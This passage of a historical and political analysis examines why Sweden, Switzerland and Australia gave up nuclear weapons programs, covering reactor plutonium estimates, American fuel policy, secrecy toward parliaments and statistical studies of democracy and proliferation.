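The table compares that total with estimates that AB Atomenergi and ASEA, the engineering company building Marviken, made between 1958 and 1962.

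| Reactor | Weapons plutonium per year | Weapons per year | Time to make 600 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ågesta | 19 kg | 3 | 32 years |
| Separate military reactor (1958 study) | 40 kg | 6–7 | 15 years |
| Marviken, "guaranteed" output | 70 kg | 11–12 | 9 years |
| Marviken, highest estimate | 125 kg | 20–21 | 5 years |

Ågesta alone would have needed until the mid-1990s to produce enough plutonium. Marviken, which was due to start in 1968, could in theory have produced enough by 1973. But to guarantee even 70 kilograms a year, it would have needed aluminum-clad fuel, and ASEA said the reactor could not generate electricity with that fuel.

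Separating the plutonium would have caused further delay. In April 1962 AB Atomenergi completed a preliminary design for a reprocessing plant costing 116 million crowns at Sannäs, on the west coast. The company expected the plant to produce 270 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than twice Marviken's highest estimated output. But that figure probably assumed ordinary civil fuel, which contains much more plutonium than fuel removed early for weapons.

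In its 1958 study, AB Atomenergi expected to use 60 to 70 tons of uranium for every 40 kilograms of weapons plutonium. The Sannäs plant could have processed 250 kilograms of uranium a day, or about 90 tons a year if it ran every day. That would have yielded only 50 to 60 kilograms of weapons plutonium a year. Producing enough plutonium for 100 weapons would have taken at least ten years, whichever reactor supplied the fuel.

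AB Atomenergi bought land for a reprocessing plant but never built it. Jonter writes that the civil program did not expect to need reprocessing until 1975, so a weapons program would have had to pay for it much earlier.

Sweden was also short of heavy water. It had about 50 tons that no foreign supplier had the right to inspect, and needed about 50 more. It could buy heavy water cheaply from the United States, but only for peaceful use. Norway was the other possible supplier, though nobody was sure it could deliver enough. AB Atomenergi tested production in Sweden but abandoned its pilot plant in 1961. Its managing director, Harry Brynielsson, had told FOA the previous October that a full-scale plant would serve no civil need.

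### Cheap fuel with conditions

The United States began to relax its controls in the mid-1950s under its Atoms for Peace program, which offered friendly countries help with civil nuclear energy. A January 1956 agreement allowed Sweden to buy enriched uranium for research if it promised not to use the uranium for weapons. American officials had decided they could influence foreign programs better by supplying them than by refusing to help.

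At the end of the 1950s the United States cut its uranium prices sharply. A Swedish government advisory body calculated in 1959 that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American uranium. Its industry representatives wanted to import American uranium and accept foreign inspections. Most of the other members preferred to keep Sweden self-sufficient, and work continued on a large uranium plant at Ranstad, Jonter writes.

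The private companies grew more doubtful as light-water reactors proved reliable in the United States and their fuel became cheaper. In 1965 a private consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial light-water reactor, Oskarshamn 1, from ASEA. The following year the United States guaranteed Sweden enough uranium for its first six power reactors, with deliveries until 1996. Sweden again promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes.

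Marviken's fuel and heavy water came with restrictions too. Planners had considered switching to Swedish natural uranium after the first load of fuel, but they thought the change would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. About 164 tons of the heavy water were under American inspection, so Swedish fuel alone would not have freed the reactor for weapons work.

Marviken was almost ready to start in 1968, but by 1969 several foreign studies had found that superheating brought only small gains. Superheating could also corrode the fuel and make the reactor difficult to control. Removing the superheating system would have cost 40 million crowns and delayed the project by about two years. Sweden canceled Marviken in May 1970, four months after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bo Aler, who became AB Atomenergi's managing director that year, later told Jonter that the falling price of enriched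 uranium was the most important reason for the cancellation.

### Did the electricity industry decide?

Jonter argues that Sweden's weapons plan depended on the civil program for its reactors, uranium and reprocessing, and that the planners lost all three when heavy-water reactors no longer made economic sense for generating electricity. According to a review in Connections, his 2016 book, *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, focuses on the decision to combine the two programs. He argues there that combining them also made Sweden dependent on American technology, which gave the United States a way to discourage it from building the bomb.

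The engineers and companies paid some attention to weapons. AB Atomenergi carried out eight studies for FOA between 1958 and 1964 on how to produce weapons plutonium. In January 1962 ASEA advised against shrinking Marviken's core, partly to preserve the reactor's possible military use. But most of AB Atomenergi's engineers cared mainly about heat and electricity, and by 1965 ASEA was building light-water reactors.

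What these organizations were willing to pay is a better test of how much they wanted a bomb. At a meeting in October 1960, Brynielsson objected to AB Atomenergi paying the whole cost of a reprocessing plant, then estimated at 60 million crowns. Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, replied that the armed forces were unlikely to pay it either. Even at a meeting with the chief of the defense staff, most speakers preferred enriched uranium for Marviken because it was cheaper, according to Jonter's 2010 article. The utilities were therefore not alone in putting cost ahead of the weapons option.

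### Was American pricing deliberate?

According to Jonter's 2019 article, the United States tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by lowering the price of enriched uranium to draw countries toward light-water reactors, whose fuel came with a ban on weapons use.

The ban was certainly deliberate. The motive for the price cuts is less clear, because cheap fuel also helped American companies sell reactors, and a purely commercial cut could have had the same effect in Sweden. Jonter described the cuts in his 2002 report without giving a motive. American officials probably welcomed both the reactor sales and the effect in Sweden. The policy worked slowly, since Sweden continued with heavy water for several years after the first cuts.

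### Could Sweden have built a military reactor?

Sweden could have built a separate reactor for weapons, which is the strongest evidence against a purely technological explanation. AB Atomenergi recommended this in January 1958 and reached the same conclusion in later studies. A reactor that made only plutonium would be simpler and cheaper than one that also had to supply electricity.

In 1962 a secret panel of planners known as the nuclear device group estimated the cost of 100 weapons and their delivery systems. A program with a separate reactor and a squadron of attack aircraft would cost 1,115 million crowns, while one with Marviken and missiles would cost 1,812 million. The two plans used different delivery systems, so the choice of reactor does not explain the whole difference. The panel thought Sweden could afford a program, which would take about 5 percent of the defense budget over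 ten years, or 2.7 percent over fifteen.

Ministers could defend Ågesta and Marviken as energy projects, as John Gorton did with Jervis Bay in Australia, but they would have had to admit the purpose of a separate reactor built only for weapons plutonium.

In 1965 senior Swedish officers proposed keeping the military route open by spending 50 million crowns on design work and stockpiling materials, so that Sweden could start production quickly after a decision. FOA prepared a plan, but the government rejected it in its 1966 budget proposals and the Riksdag agreed. Jonter concludes that Sweden still had alternatives after the civil program changed course, but politicians were unwilling to pay for them.

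The timing also suggests that politics came first. Tage Erlander had privately turned against the bomb by 1961, three years before AB Atomenergi ordered enriched fuel for Marviken. A government determined to have the bomb would probably have insisted on natural uranium, as the Riksdag originally had, or paid for a military reactor. The change to light water removed the cheapest and least conspicuous route to a bomb, which made restraint easier for leaders who already had little wish to go ahead.

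### How close was Sweden in 1965?

In the 1980s, Christer Larsson, a journalist at the magazine *Ny Teknik*, wrote that Sweden had completed all its preparations by 1965. As Jonter summarizes it, Larsson was referring to preparations for starting a weapons program, so even if he was right, Sweden would still have had to carry out the program. The popular claim that Sweden was only months from a bomb in 1965 resembles Larsson's but goes further.

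The plutonium records make it very hard to believe that Sweden was only months from a weapon. By the end of 1965, AB Atomenergi had imported about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium and returned 500 grams. The remaining 600 grams were about a tenth of what FOA thought a single weapon needed. Ågesta's used fuel contained more plutonium, but Sweden had no plant that could separate it on the necessary scale.

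Sweden was much closer in knowledge. In 1961 military planners thought it could already build a crude device if it had the material. Ågesta could have produced 6 kilograms of weapons plutonium in about four months, which may be why the claim sounds plausible. But in 1960 AB Atomenergi expected a reprocessing plant to take about two and a half years to build. On that estimate, a plant begun in early 1965 would have been ready in the second half of 1967 at the earliest. A makeshift plant for one bomb might have been faster, though engineers would have had to process roughly ten tons of highly radioactive fuel. Jonter estimates that even in 1968 Sweden would probably have needed several years to produce the first weapon of its planned series.

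Official forecasts also put the bomb no closer in 1962 than in 1955. In 1955 FOA expected production to take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if the work was rushed. In 1958 it thought a prototype could be ready in 1966, seven years after a decision. By 1962 delays in the civil program had pushed the expected date of the first weapon back to 1972, ten years away.

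## What parliaments and the public were not told

In all three countries, ministers and officials withheld a good deal from parliaments, parties and voters, who can restrain a weapons program only if they know about it. In Sweden, FOA's forecasts of how long a bomb would take were secret, so few voters or members of parliament could have known whether their country was six months or ten years away from one.

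### A small circle in Stockholm

A small circle handled the question of Sweden's nuclear weapons until the commander-in-chief's report of 1954, and parliament funded the research without learning much about it. The commander-in-chief applied for research money on 17 August 1945, the same day his representative asked FOA for a report on the atomic bomb. According to Jonter, he did not mention nuclear weapons in the application and asked for funds that were not tied to any particular subject. Parliament approved 1.625 million crowns. In the next application, which was secret, FOA called the bomb an urgent research task, and parliament approved 3.5 million.

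In 1953, Sigvard Eklund, head of research at AB Atomenergi, wrote a study of what producing bombs would require. Because of its "highly secret nature", only eight people were chosen to review it. One was Torsten Gustafson, the physicist who advised Tage Erlander.

Bengt Nordenskiöld, the head of the Swedish air force, had publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1952, but Swedes could not know what work scientists were doing on them.

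### Research beyond the mandate

In the 1958 bill on protection research, the Swedish government promised that no work aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons would take place without parliament's approval. The rejected design program would have employed 395 people and cost about 120 million crowns from 1959 to 1965. The protection program called for 283 people and 100 million crowns. The costs were so close that members could hardly have told from the budget which program FOA was carrying out.

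On the commander-in-chief's instructions, FOA soon asked for another 5.6 million crowns for the 1960–61 budget year to prepare for designing a weapon. Defense minister Sven Andersson refused because this would conflict with the 1958 decision. In May 1960 the government prohibited FOA from doing research aimed at producing "basic technical and economic information" for making or testing nuclear weapons.

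In September 1959, FOA had already asked AB Atomenergi to study the production of weapons plutonium. The company delivered detailed reports on costs, staff and the site of a plant in the spring and summer of 1960. FOA also worked on how Sweden might deliver the weapons. It gave Saab the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton warhead for a missile study, and told the head of the army that a 15-centimeter gun could fire a 40-kilogram nuclear shell.

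Jonter concludes that FOA exceeded its limits on a few occasions, most clearly with the plutonium reports. He considers two possible defenses. FOA may have been acting for the commander-in-chief, whom the directive did not bind, or the directive may have prohibited research but not compiling information. He objects that either would make the limit nearly pointless, because the same work could continue under another name.

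From the 1962–63 budget year, the government left the prohibition out of FOA's instructions. The reason is unknown, but Jonter suspects that ministers wanted the work to continue and thought parliament would refuse if they asked. He looks for violations only up to that point, so his "few occasions" cover four years. But he describes no vote by which parliament released the government from its 1958 promise, so on a stricter reading, later design work could also count as a violation.

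### Who had the whole picture?

FOA, AB Atomenergi and Saab each handled a different part of the work. When Jonter studied AB Atomenergi's share, its cooperation with FOA was still "far from clear". The arms control researcher Andreas Persbo writes in *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that nobody had access to the complete picture, so people's recollections of the program became increasingly fragmented.

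A few people at the top could probably see most of the program, even if the engineers could not. The secret panel that reported in 1962 considered weapon design, plutonium, aircraft and costs together. Jonter thinks the government knew what the secret studies were about, and that Andersson in particular must have known.

Parliament could have learned more than it did, because its standing committee on defense had the right to see secret information about nuclear weapons. Most members of parliament, Jonter writes, "lived in blissful ignorance" of the decisions. The committee's access weakens the charge that the government simply deceived parliament, but it was a poor form of control, since members who read secret papers presumably could not use them in a public debate.

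In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, got a fairly frank account when he asked the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg whether Sweden was planning nuclear weapons. Rydberg denied that Sweden had a weapons program but said its protection research was producing knowledge it could use if it decided to build nuclear weapons. Attentive Swedes might have guessed this, because the Social Democrats had admitted in their published report on nuclear weapons that protection research and weapons research overlapped.

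### The "atomic scandal" of 1985

On 25 April 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* published *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* (Larsson, 1985), which drew on a year of work, hundreds of interviews and many previously secret documents. The magazine thanked FOA and the defense staff for their help but complained that Olof Palme, the prime minister, had been less open. Palme had been secretary of the Social Democratic committee that recommended postponing the decision in 1959.

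Larsson alleged that a small group of ministers, officers and researchers had misled the public, parliament and even part of the government. FOA had worked on weapons design and plutonium production while officially doing protection research.

Defense minister Anders Thunborg called reports that Sweden possessed nuclear weapons "utterly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*. His denial did not address Larsson's accusation that the government had conducted secret research. FOA confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972, two years after Sweden ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said these were approved experiments on how conventional explosives affect plutonium, and that the plutonium had not detonated.

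Thunborg asked Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer in his own ministry, to investigate. In 1987 Forssberg rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He found that FOA had followed the government's rules and that the government had kept parliament informed. But he also found that preserving the freedom to make nuclear weapons had been "an important secondary motive" for the research until 1968, and that parliament had accepted some design work.

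*Nuclear Orphans*, an American Affairs essay on European nuclear weapons, describes Forssberg's 1987 report as claiming that nothing had happened, and cites a book on the Swedish program that found the report not entirely truthful. The essay's description is unfair to Forssberg, who acknowledged extensive research. The dispute is over whether FOA had permission for that research.

Jonter has the better argument on that point. Forssberg did not examine the wording of the 1960 directive in detail. He suggested that ministers had dropped the directive because it was stricter than parliament's 1958 decision. Jonter replies that if the 1958 decision had been so permissive, the Social Democratic committee and the defense minister would not have needed to call for broader research. Forssberg was also judging his own ministry's conduct, and outsiders could not check his report for eight years because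 the material behind it stayed secret until May 1995.

Jonter also rejects Larsson's claim that military aims controlled the civil reactor program, and he finds it hard to agree that parliament was misled. Jonter's study was not fully independent, because the Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned it to show international inspectors that weapons research had ended. But the inspectorate had no obvious reason to want a finding that FOA had exceeded its limits decades earlier. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped Jonter declassify files, disagreed with his analysis of protection research.

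### Swiss secrets and Swiss leaks

The Swiss government misled parliament from the beginning. In 1946 Karl Kobelt assured members that no nuclear armament was planned, which Stussi-Lauterburg calls "a rather liberal interpretation" of the study commission's secret instructions. Members who supported the research could not know that part of it was aimed at building a bomb.

A second group, set up to study acquiring nuclear weapons, first met on 29 March 1957. Louis de Montmollin, the chief of the General Staff, declared the matter secret and forbade contact with anyone he had not authorized. Nine men knew about the work: five officers, three government officials and the director of a reactor company. In July 1958 the government announced publicly that it aimed to acquire nuclear weapons, but voters still did not know about the group's work.

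By 1964 some planners wanted more openness. Paul Schmid, an expert who had drawn up a plan for the preparatory work, said it went against his character "to constantly have to lie". Jakob Annasohn, by then chief of the General Staff, supported Schmid in a conversation with the defense minister on 14 May, arguing that preliminary studies did not commit Switzerland to acquiring a bomb. Nothing came of the suggestion. Annasohn was one of the bomb's strongest advocates, so he evidently did not think publicity would ruin its chances. Voters had, after all, refused to limit nuclear weapons a year earlier.

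The secrecy around the Swiss work was failing. The Americans had apparently heard about the 1963 report on domestic manufacture before planners had finished it. In December 1964 Helmut Hubacher, a member of the lower house, asked whether any body in the Military Department was working on nuclear armament, or on making or testing nuclear weapons in Switzerland, and who belonged to it. He was well informed, since a planner had signed a paper on domestic tests that April. But the government had cut the work to one specialist six months earlier, so his question cannot have caused the cut.

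In September 1958 Alfred Schaller, another member of parliament, wrote in the magazine *Schweizer Illustrierte Zeitung* about the uranium from Belgium and said that tons of it were stored at Wimmis. Officials still kept classifying documents about the stock. When ministers accepted international control of it in 1981, they thought they were giving up a secret, because everyone seems to have forgotten the article.

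In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for some of the studies by the committee responsible for keeping Switzerland a threshold state. He already knew their authors and titles. The committee's technical secretary wanted to trade some of the studies for German material, although such contacts required the Federal Council's permission. The files do not make clear whether the attaché received anything. In 1987, when the committee was 18 years old, Paul Rechsteiner, a Swiss member of parliament, had to ask whether it still existed. The government truthfully replied that it did, and that it had not decided whether to continue the committee after 1988.

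### What Australians could know

Australians knew that some politicians and officials wanted a nuclear option. John Gorton had argued for one in the Senate, Philip Baxter discussed the idea with the press, and commentators wrote about a "bomb lobby". But the public knew little about what the government had requested or studied.

Early in 1962, a UN resolution called on countries to renounce nuclear weapons. Australia declined, saying only that it had no plans to make or acquire any. The statement was defensible, but it omitted Robert Menzies's recent secret request to Britain for nuclear weapons, which he had shelved a few months earlier.

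Seaborg again learned more than most Australian voters. At a dinner in Canberra in January 1967, a scientific adviser to the defence department told him that the government was "struggling with the decision of whether to produce a nuclear weapon", a remark Seaborg recorded in his diary. Walsh could describe the government's internal arguments in detail only in 1997, after the National Archives and the foreign affairs department released new files.

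Most of the people who blocked Australia's nuclear weapons program were ministers and officials who already knew about it, so secrecy did less to protect the program than it might have in Sweden.

### Could a government have hidden a bomb?

Parliaments had less control over research than they appeared to have. The Swedish government let its own prohibition lapse without asking parliament, and Kobelt hid the aim of the Swiss research. Research was also cheap enough to go unnoticed, particularly in Switzerland.

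Production would have been much harder to hide. Even by the lowest estimate Swedish planners made in 1962, 100 weapons and their delivery systems would have cost more than nine times as much as the 1958 design program. In Switzerland, money for nuclear weapons had to appear separately in the budget. The Swedish military tried to move toward production openly and failed. In 1966 FOA asked for 6 million crowns and received 3 million, for other defense studies.

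But ministers made these refusals, and in Sweden parliament merely agreed with them. Parliament influenced policy mainly because ministers considered how it might react. They feared that members might reject a bomb, which gave them reason both to avoid proposing one and to leave the research rules vague.

A parliament can approve a budget without knowing its real purpose. Swedish and Australian ministers could present reactors as ordinary power projects, and the Swiss parliament learned that it had been misled over the Mirage only when the government needed more money. In Britain, Clement Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on its bomb by 1951 without most members of parliament knowing. Having to ask parliament for large sums was therefore probably a safeguard in Sweden and Switzerland only because ministers there were reluctant to build a bomb. A determined cabinet could have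 gone further before parliament found out.

### Records still closed or missing

FOA declassified many documents in the 1980s and 1990s, but Swedish scholars were slow to use them. The political scientist Stefan Lindström blamed "archive blindness" and thought researchers were too attached to the country's image as a neutral state. When Jonter wrote in 2001, some papers were still closed, either for national security or because treaties barred Sweden from releasing weapons information.

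In 2009 Persbo wrote on Arms Control Wonk that the most sensitive Swedish files fell under a 70-year rule and were unlikely to open before the early 2020s. He expected papers on a possible understanding with the United States about nuclear protection to stay closed until the 2030s. Some important matters may never have reached an archive, because Swedish officials can treat notes written as memory aids as private. FOA kept no detailed records of nuclear materials before 1956, so it is almost impossible to establish how much uranium and heavy water it had used by then.

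In Switzerland, the military role of Paul Scherrer, the physicist at the center of early nuclear research, is still unclear. Stussi-Lauterburg attributed this to missing sources or a lack of time to search Swiss and foreign archives, especially American ones. For the years after 1964, he had to rely on internal files that the chief of the General Staff had collected on the government's instructions.

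The Australian record is also incomplete. After Britain canceled the nuclear version of its Bloodhound missile, British defense officials suggested letting Australia join their research on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. Walsh could not establish what became of the proposal.

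## Whether democracies refrain more often than other states

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia abandoned their nuclear weapons programs, but other democracies, including Britain, France, Israel and India, built nuclear weapons, so the three cases cannot show that democracy made the difference. Political scientists have studied the question using general theories and statistical comparisons of many countries, and have found little sign that democracies as a group are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. It seems to matter more whether anyone besides the leader has both the power and the desire to stop a program.

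### Three models

In the 1990s, most American policymakers and scholars thought states sought the bomb when they faced a serious military threat they could not meet any other way. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) called this the security model and compared it with two others.

The security model does not fit these three countries well. According to this model, a state whose rival has nuclear weapons must build its own or find an ally that has them. Sweden and Switzerland faced the Soviet Union without an alliance, so on this model they should have built the bomb. Australia had an American alliance, so it should have shown the least interest. A defender of the model could answer that the two neutrals quietly relied on NATO and that Australia doubted its allies. Some evidence supports this, particularly from Swedish officers in the 1960s. But Sagan warns that scholars too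 often start from a country's decision and work backward to the change in danger that "must" have caused it.

Under the domestic politics model, a nuclear weapons program advances when its supporters control the government's decision. Those supporters usually come from the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the military, and parties whose leaders or voters want the bomb. If the model is right, a government should change its nuclear policy when domestic politics changes, even if foreign threats do not.

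Sagan's model, which explains nuclear decisions by whether domestic coalitions for the bomb form and win, fits Australia best. John Gorton and Philip Baxter never controlled the cabinet's decision, and the formal end came soon after an election. In Sweden the potential coalition broke up in the 1960s, as officers stopped pressing for the bomb and the electricity industry chose light-water reactors. Switzerland is harder to fit, because the same four parties shared the government from 1959 onward. The nearest thing to a political change there was the Mirage affair, through which the bomb lost two of its most senior advocates. Sagan admits that the model has a serious gap, since nobody has a good theory of when such coalitions form and win.

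In the norms model, weapons are partly symbols, and governments acquire what they think a modern state should have, much as some poor countries set up national airlines that make no commercial sense. In the 1950s Australian officers expected every modern military to have tactical nuclear weapons soon. By 1970 a respectable country without the bomb was expected to sign the NPT, and all three countries had done so by the end of February that year. The model explains their earlier hesitation less well, since Tage Erlander's doubts date from 1957 and the Swiss government cut its planning in 1964.

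### Trade and international norms

Etel Solingen developed the domestic explanation by asking who gains from an open economy. Banks, exporters and central banks want access to foreign markets, and they dislike expensive military and nuclear projects that put that access at risk. She expects leaders who depend on these groups to avoid the bomb, and leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism to find it more attractive.

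Argentina and Brazil are among the best evidence that democracies refrain more often. Both had nuclear programs under military rule, and both wound them down as civilian governments opened their economies. Sagan points out that a falling threat cannot explain this. Under the security model, Argentina's loss to Britain, a nuclear power, in the 1982 Falklands War should have made it want the bomb more.

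Sweden and Switzerland fit Solingen's argument in a general way, since both depended on exports. Swiss industry came to support the treaty partly to protect its supplies of uranium and reactors. In Australia, the prime minister who most wanted a bomb was also an economic nationalist. But the argument explains which countries were likely to refrain better than when they would do so. Sweden depended on trade both in 1955, when its leaders wanted nuclear weapons, and in 1968, when they no longer did. The argument fits France less well, since France continued building its bomb while helping to found the European Common Market.

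Maria Rost Rublee argues that an international norm against acquiring nuclear weapons emerged from the mid-1950s and led to the NPT. According to the summary in Jonter and Rosengren, Rublee thinks such a norm can change a government's behavior in three ways:

- **Persuasion.** Leaders come to believe that the bomb would make their country less safe.
- **Social conformity.** Leaders still want the option, but the cost of defying other countries has become too high.
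- **Identification.** Leaders want their country to resemble others they admire.

These distinctions are useful because the three countries' leaders signed for different reasons. Erlander was persuaded, but not by the treaty, which did not exist until more than ten years later. Gorton conformed by signing after most comparable countries had, and he did not intend to ratify. The Swiss government also seems to have conformed, since it waited for West Germany and worried about its uranium supply.

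Solingen doubts that anyone can credit the treaty itself without ruling out pressure from great powers, security guarantees and domestic politics. To rule these out, scholars would have to compare how governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages before they signed. The Australian records are better suited to this than most, and they support Solingen's doubt, because several things besides the treaty had changed in the months before Gorton signed.

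### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that separates exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. States were more likely to move through these stages if they were economically developed, faced external threats, had no security guarantee from a great power and traded little. The last two results support the arguments about American protection and open economies.

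Studies have found no clear evidence that democracies refrain from seeking nuclear weapons more often than other states. Singh and Way measured democracy with the Polity index, which scores countries on how they choose their leaders and limit their power. Neither a country's score nor a recent move toward democracy reliably predicted whether it would explore or pursue the bomb. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke likewise found in 2007 that democracy had a negligible effect on both pursuit and acquisition. Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were somewhat more prone to proliferate, and suggested that voters might push governments toward the bomb.

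Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argue that these studies divided governments into the wrong groups. They separate "personalist" dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army, the ruling party and the state, from all other governments. For the years up to 1999, they identified such regimes using eight questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favor.

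The data cover 1946 to 2009. The table shows how often each group was pursuing nuclear weapons, according to two lists of weapons programs. Each country counts once for every year until it acquires a nuclear weapon.

| Source of program dates | Personalist dictatorships | All other governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and Way, updated | 7.0% of years | 2.1% of years |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% of years | 2.7% of years |

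Personalist dictatorships were pursuing the bomb two to three times as often as other governments. The gap grew when Way and Weeks allowed for differences in wealth, military resources and the number of neighboring states. Among countries with economies large enough to make a program plausible, the odds of pursuit were about five to six times as high for personalist dictatorships.

Those figures count every year a state spent on a program, so they could be misleading if dictators were simply slow. Libya, for example, spent more than thirty years on a program that never produced a bomb. A second test therefore looked only at when programs started. In one version of it, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start a program in a given year. The results were less certain, and some missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, because only 15 to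 17 programs started in the whole period.

A personal dictator may seek nuclear weapons partly because he fears that a strong army might overthrow him, and nuclear weapons offer protection from foreigners without giving his generals more power. It may also matter that few people around him can refuse him. Party committees and military juntas can restrain a leader too, so on this view democracies share an important safeguard with many dictatorships.

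This does not show that democracies are especially restrained, because the comparison group includes both democracies and the less personalist dictatorships. For a test that separates out those dictatorships, the paper reports only that the result for personalist regimes hardly changed. It also cites research by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan suggesting that democracies keep their promises better once they have joined the NPT. Democracy may therefore matter most in whether states comply with the treaty after joining.

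### Why the results depend on a few countries

Whether Sweden counts as a democracy that pursued nuclear weapons depends on how a program is defined. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, count a Swedish program from 1946 to 1969, so their list includes 24 years in which a democracy was pursuing the bomb. Singh and Way don't list any of those years as pursuit because they think Sweden never got beyond exploring.

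The 1946 start date for Sweden is also hard to defend. Jo and Gartzke normally date a program from the year a country's highest decision maker authorized it. For programs outside the five recognized nuclear powers, they look for a noticeable increase in activity, such as building large reactors or a reprocessing plant. They chose 1946 because FOA had begun to gather resources for the work, but Sweden had neither type of facility then, and no Swedish government ever authorized a bomb.

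The dataset counts no program in Australia because it treats the country's involvement in British weapons work in the 1950s as part of a British-led project. This leaves out the 1968 cost estimates and the Jervis Bay reactor, although the cabinet never authorized a bomb then either. The dataset also omits Switzerland. For Yugoslavia, its codebook gives a start date of 1948 in one line and 1953 in the next.

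Jo and Gartzke list 21 countries with nuclear weapons programs, six of which were democracies when they began: the United States, Britain, France, Israel, India and Sweden. Of these six, only Sweden stopped without building a bomb. But they mention a longer list by Ariel Levite, who adds eight countries that tried and gave up, including Switzerland, Norway, Canada and Italy.

| | Democracies that built the bomb | Other states that built it |
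| --- | --- | --- |
| Jo and Gartzke's list | 5 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| With Levite's eight countries | 5 of 12 | 5 of 17 |

Almost all the democracies on the shorter list finished the programs they started, but more than half of those on the longer list gave up. Democracies still finished more often than other states on both lists, perhaps because the early ones were rich and scientifically advanced. Some classifications are debatable, particularly Pakistan's. Two of the dictatorships, Germany and Japan, lost a world war before they could finish.

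A minister's refusal to authorize a program is the kind of restraint this question is about, but the shorter list doesn't count it as giving up a program. Australia and Switzerland stopped at that stage. A study that counts only authorized programs is therefore likely to miss much of what domestic opponents achieve.

Alliances also make the effect of democracy hard to isolate. Democracies may find it easier to get American protection, and protection may make the bomb less attractive. If so, a study that compares only countries with equal protection would leave out one of the ways democracy leads to restraint. Way and Weeks avoid controlling for alliances in their main results for this reason. But leaving alliances out also has a drawback, since some countries have allies for reasons unrelated to how they are governed.

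The statistics still have some use despite these problems. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested its forecasting models against Singh and Way's categories and found that adding social factors to technical ones improved the predictions. But there have been too few programs to determine statistically whether parliaments, parties or voters stopped any particular one.

### How four democracies went ahead

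The democracies that built the bomb also had cabinets, finance ministries and parliaments. Britain's program began in 1941 under Winston Churchill's wartime government and later joined the American one. In 1947 Clement Attlee kept the ministers who objected to the cost out of the decision to build a British bomb, and most members of parliament did not know about the spending. Australia had similar institutions, but its treasurer and external affairs minister were present when the cabinet argued about the NPT.

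Frequent changes of government help opponents of a bomb only if one of the new leaders wants to stop it. In France, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorized a nuclear weapons program on 26 December 1954, according to Jo and Gartzke, and an office for weapons development opened two days later. His government fell within weeks. Several others followed before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, but none ended the work. In Australia, William McMahon did change the direction of nuclear policy after becoming prime minister.

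In Israel, secrecy probably removed most of the possible obstacles to a nuclear weapons program. Jo and Gartzke date the program to 1955, when David Ben-Gurion was defense minister, though they admit the evidence is circumstantial. Officials recruited scientists for a "most secret national project". A campaign like the one by the Swedish women's federation could hardly have formed against a project that so few people knew about.

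India is the most useful comparison because for several years it somewhat resembled Sweden. After China's nuclear test in October 1964, the Indian prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building a bomb, partly because it was estimated to cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have 50 bombs for less than $21 million, but his figure left out the cost of the reactors, the plutonium separation plants and taking scientists away from other work.

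Shastri's Congress party was divided, and he compromised by letting scientists prepare a "peaceful" nuclear explosion that India could carry out within six months of a political decision. Like Erlander, he allowed some of the research that supporters of the bomb wanted and postponed the decision.

Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Sagan writes that Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the preparations. Jo and Gartzke credit the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, with canceling the project, and add that a group of scientists carried on without authorization from 1967 to 1971. After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted the bomb allied themselves with the defense laboratories and lobbied Gandhi directly.

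Early in 1974, Indira Gandhi made the final decision to test a nuclear device with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how they might use the weapon. The defense minister reportedly heard about the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. To Sagan, this suggests that defense was not the test's main purpose. Gandhi's government was unpopular after a recession and riots, and it was breaking a railway strike when India tested the device on 18 May. Her support rose by a third in the following month. In a June poll, 90 percent of those who knew about the test said they were proud of it.

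Sagan concedes that nobody knows why Gandhi approved the test, and that the strike may also have helped her popularity. Still, the Indian case shows that a postponement can be fragile, since one opponent at the head of the nuclear agency held up the work and his death removed the obstacle. In Sweden, opposition was spread across the governing party, the foreign ministry and eventually most of the public, so no single death or resignation could have had the same effect. The Indian public also rewarded Gandhi for the explosion, while Erlander had little reason by the mid-1960s to expect the same from Swedish voters.

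These countries also differed from the three that refrained in their reasons for wanting a bomb. Britain and France wanted to remain great powers, India had lost a war to China in 1962, and Israel had hostile neighbors. Leaders with strong reasons to want a bomb were also more motivated to get around their opponents, so their determination may partly explain why the vetoes were weak.

### Comparing Sweden with Switzerland

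Comparing countries that were alike to begin with can reduce this problem. Thomas Jonter proposed such a study of Sweden and Switzerland in his conference report with Emma Rosengren. Both countries were neutral, technically advanced and dependent on exports. In both, military officers were the first to push for nuclear weapons, arguing that a neutral state needed them to convince the superpowers that it could defend itself. Both also tied their weapons plans to civil nuclear power.

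Jonter and Rosengren present the study as a plan with untested hypotheses. Jonter expected that relying on civil reactors had made both countries dependent on American technology, and that the resulting delays had given opponents time to organize. He also expected that public opinion had moved against the bomb in both countries, and that leaders had changed their minds as an international norm became established. He planned to trace individual leaders' views over time through diaries, speeches and parliamentary debates.

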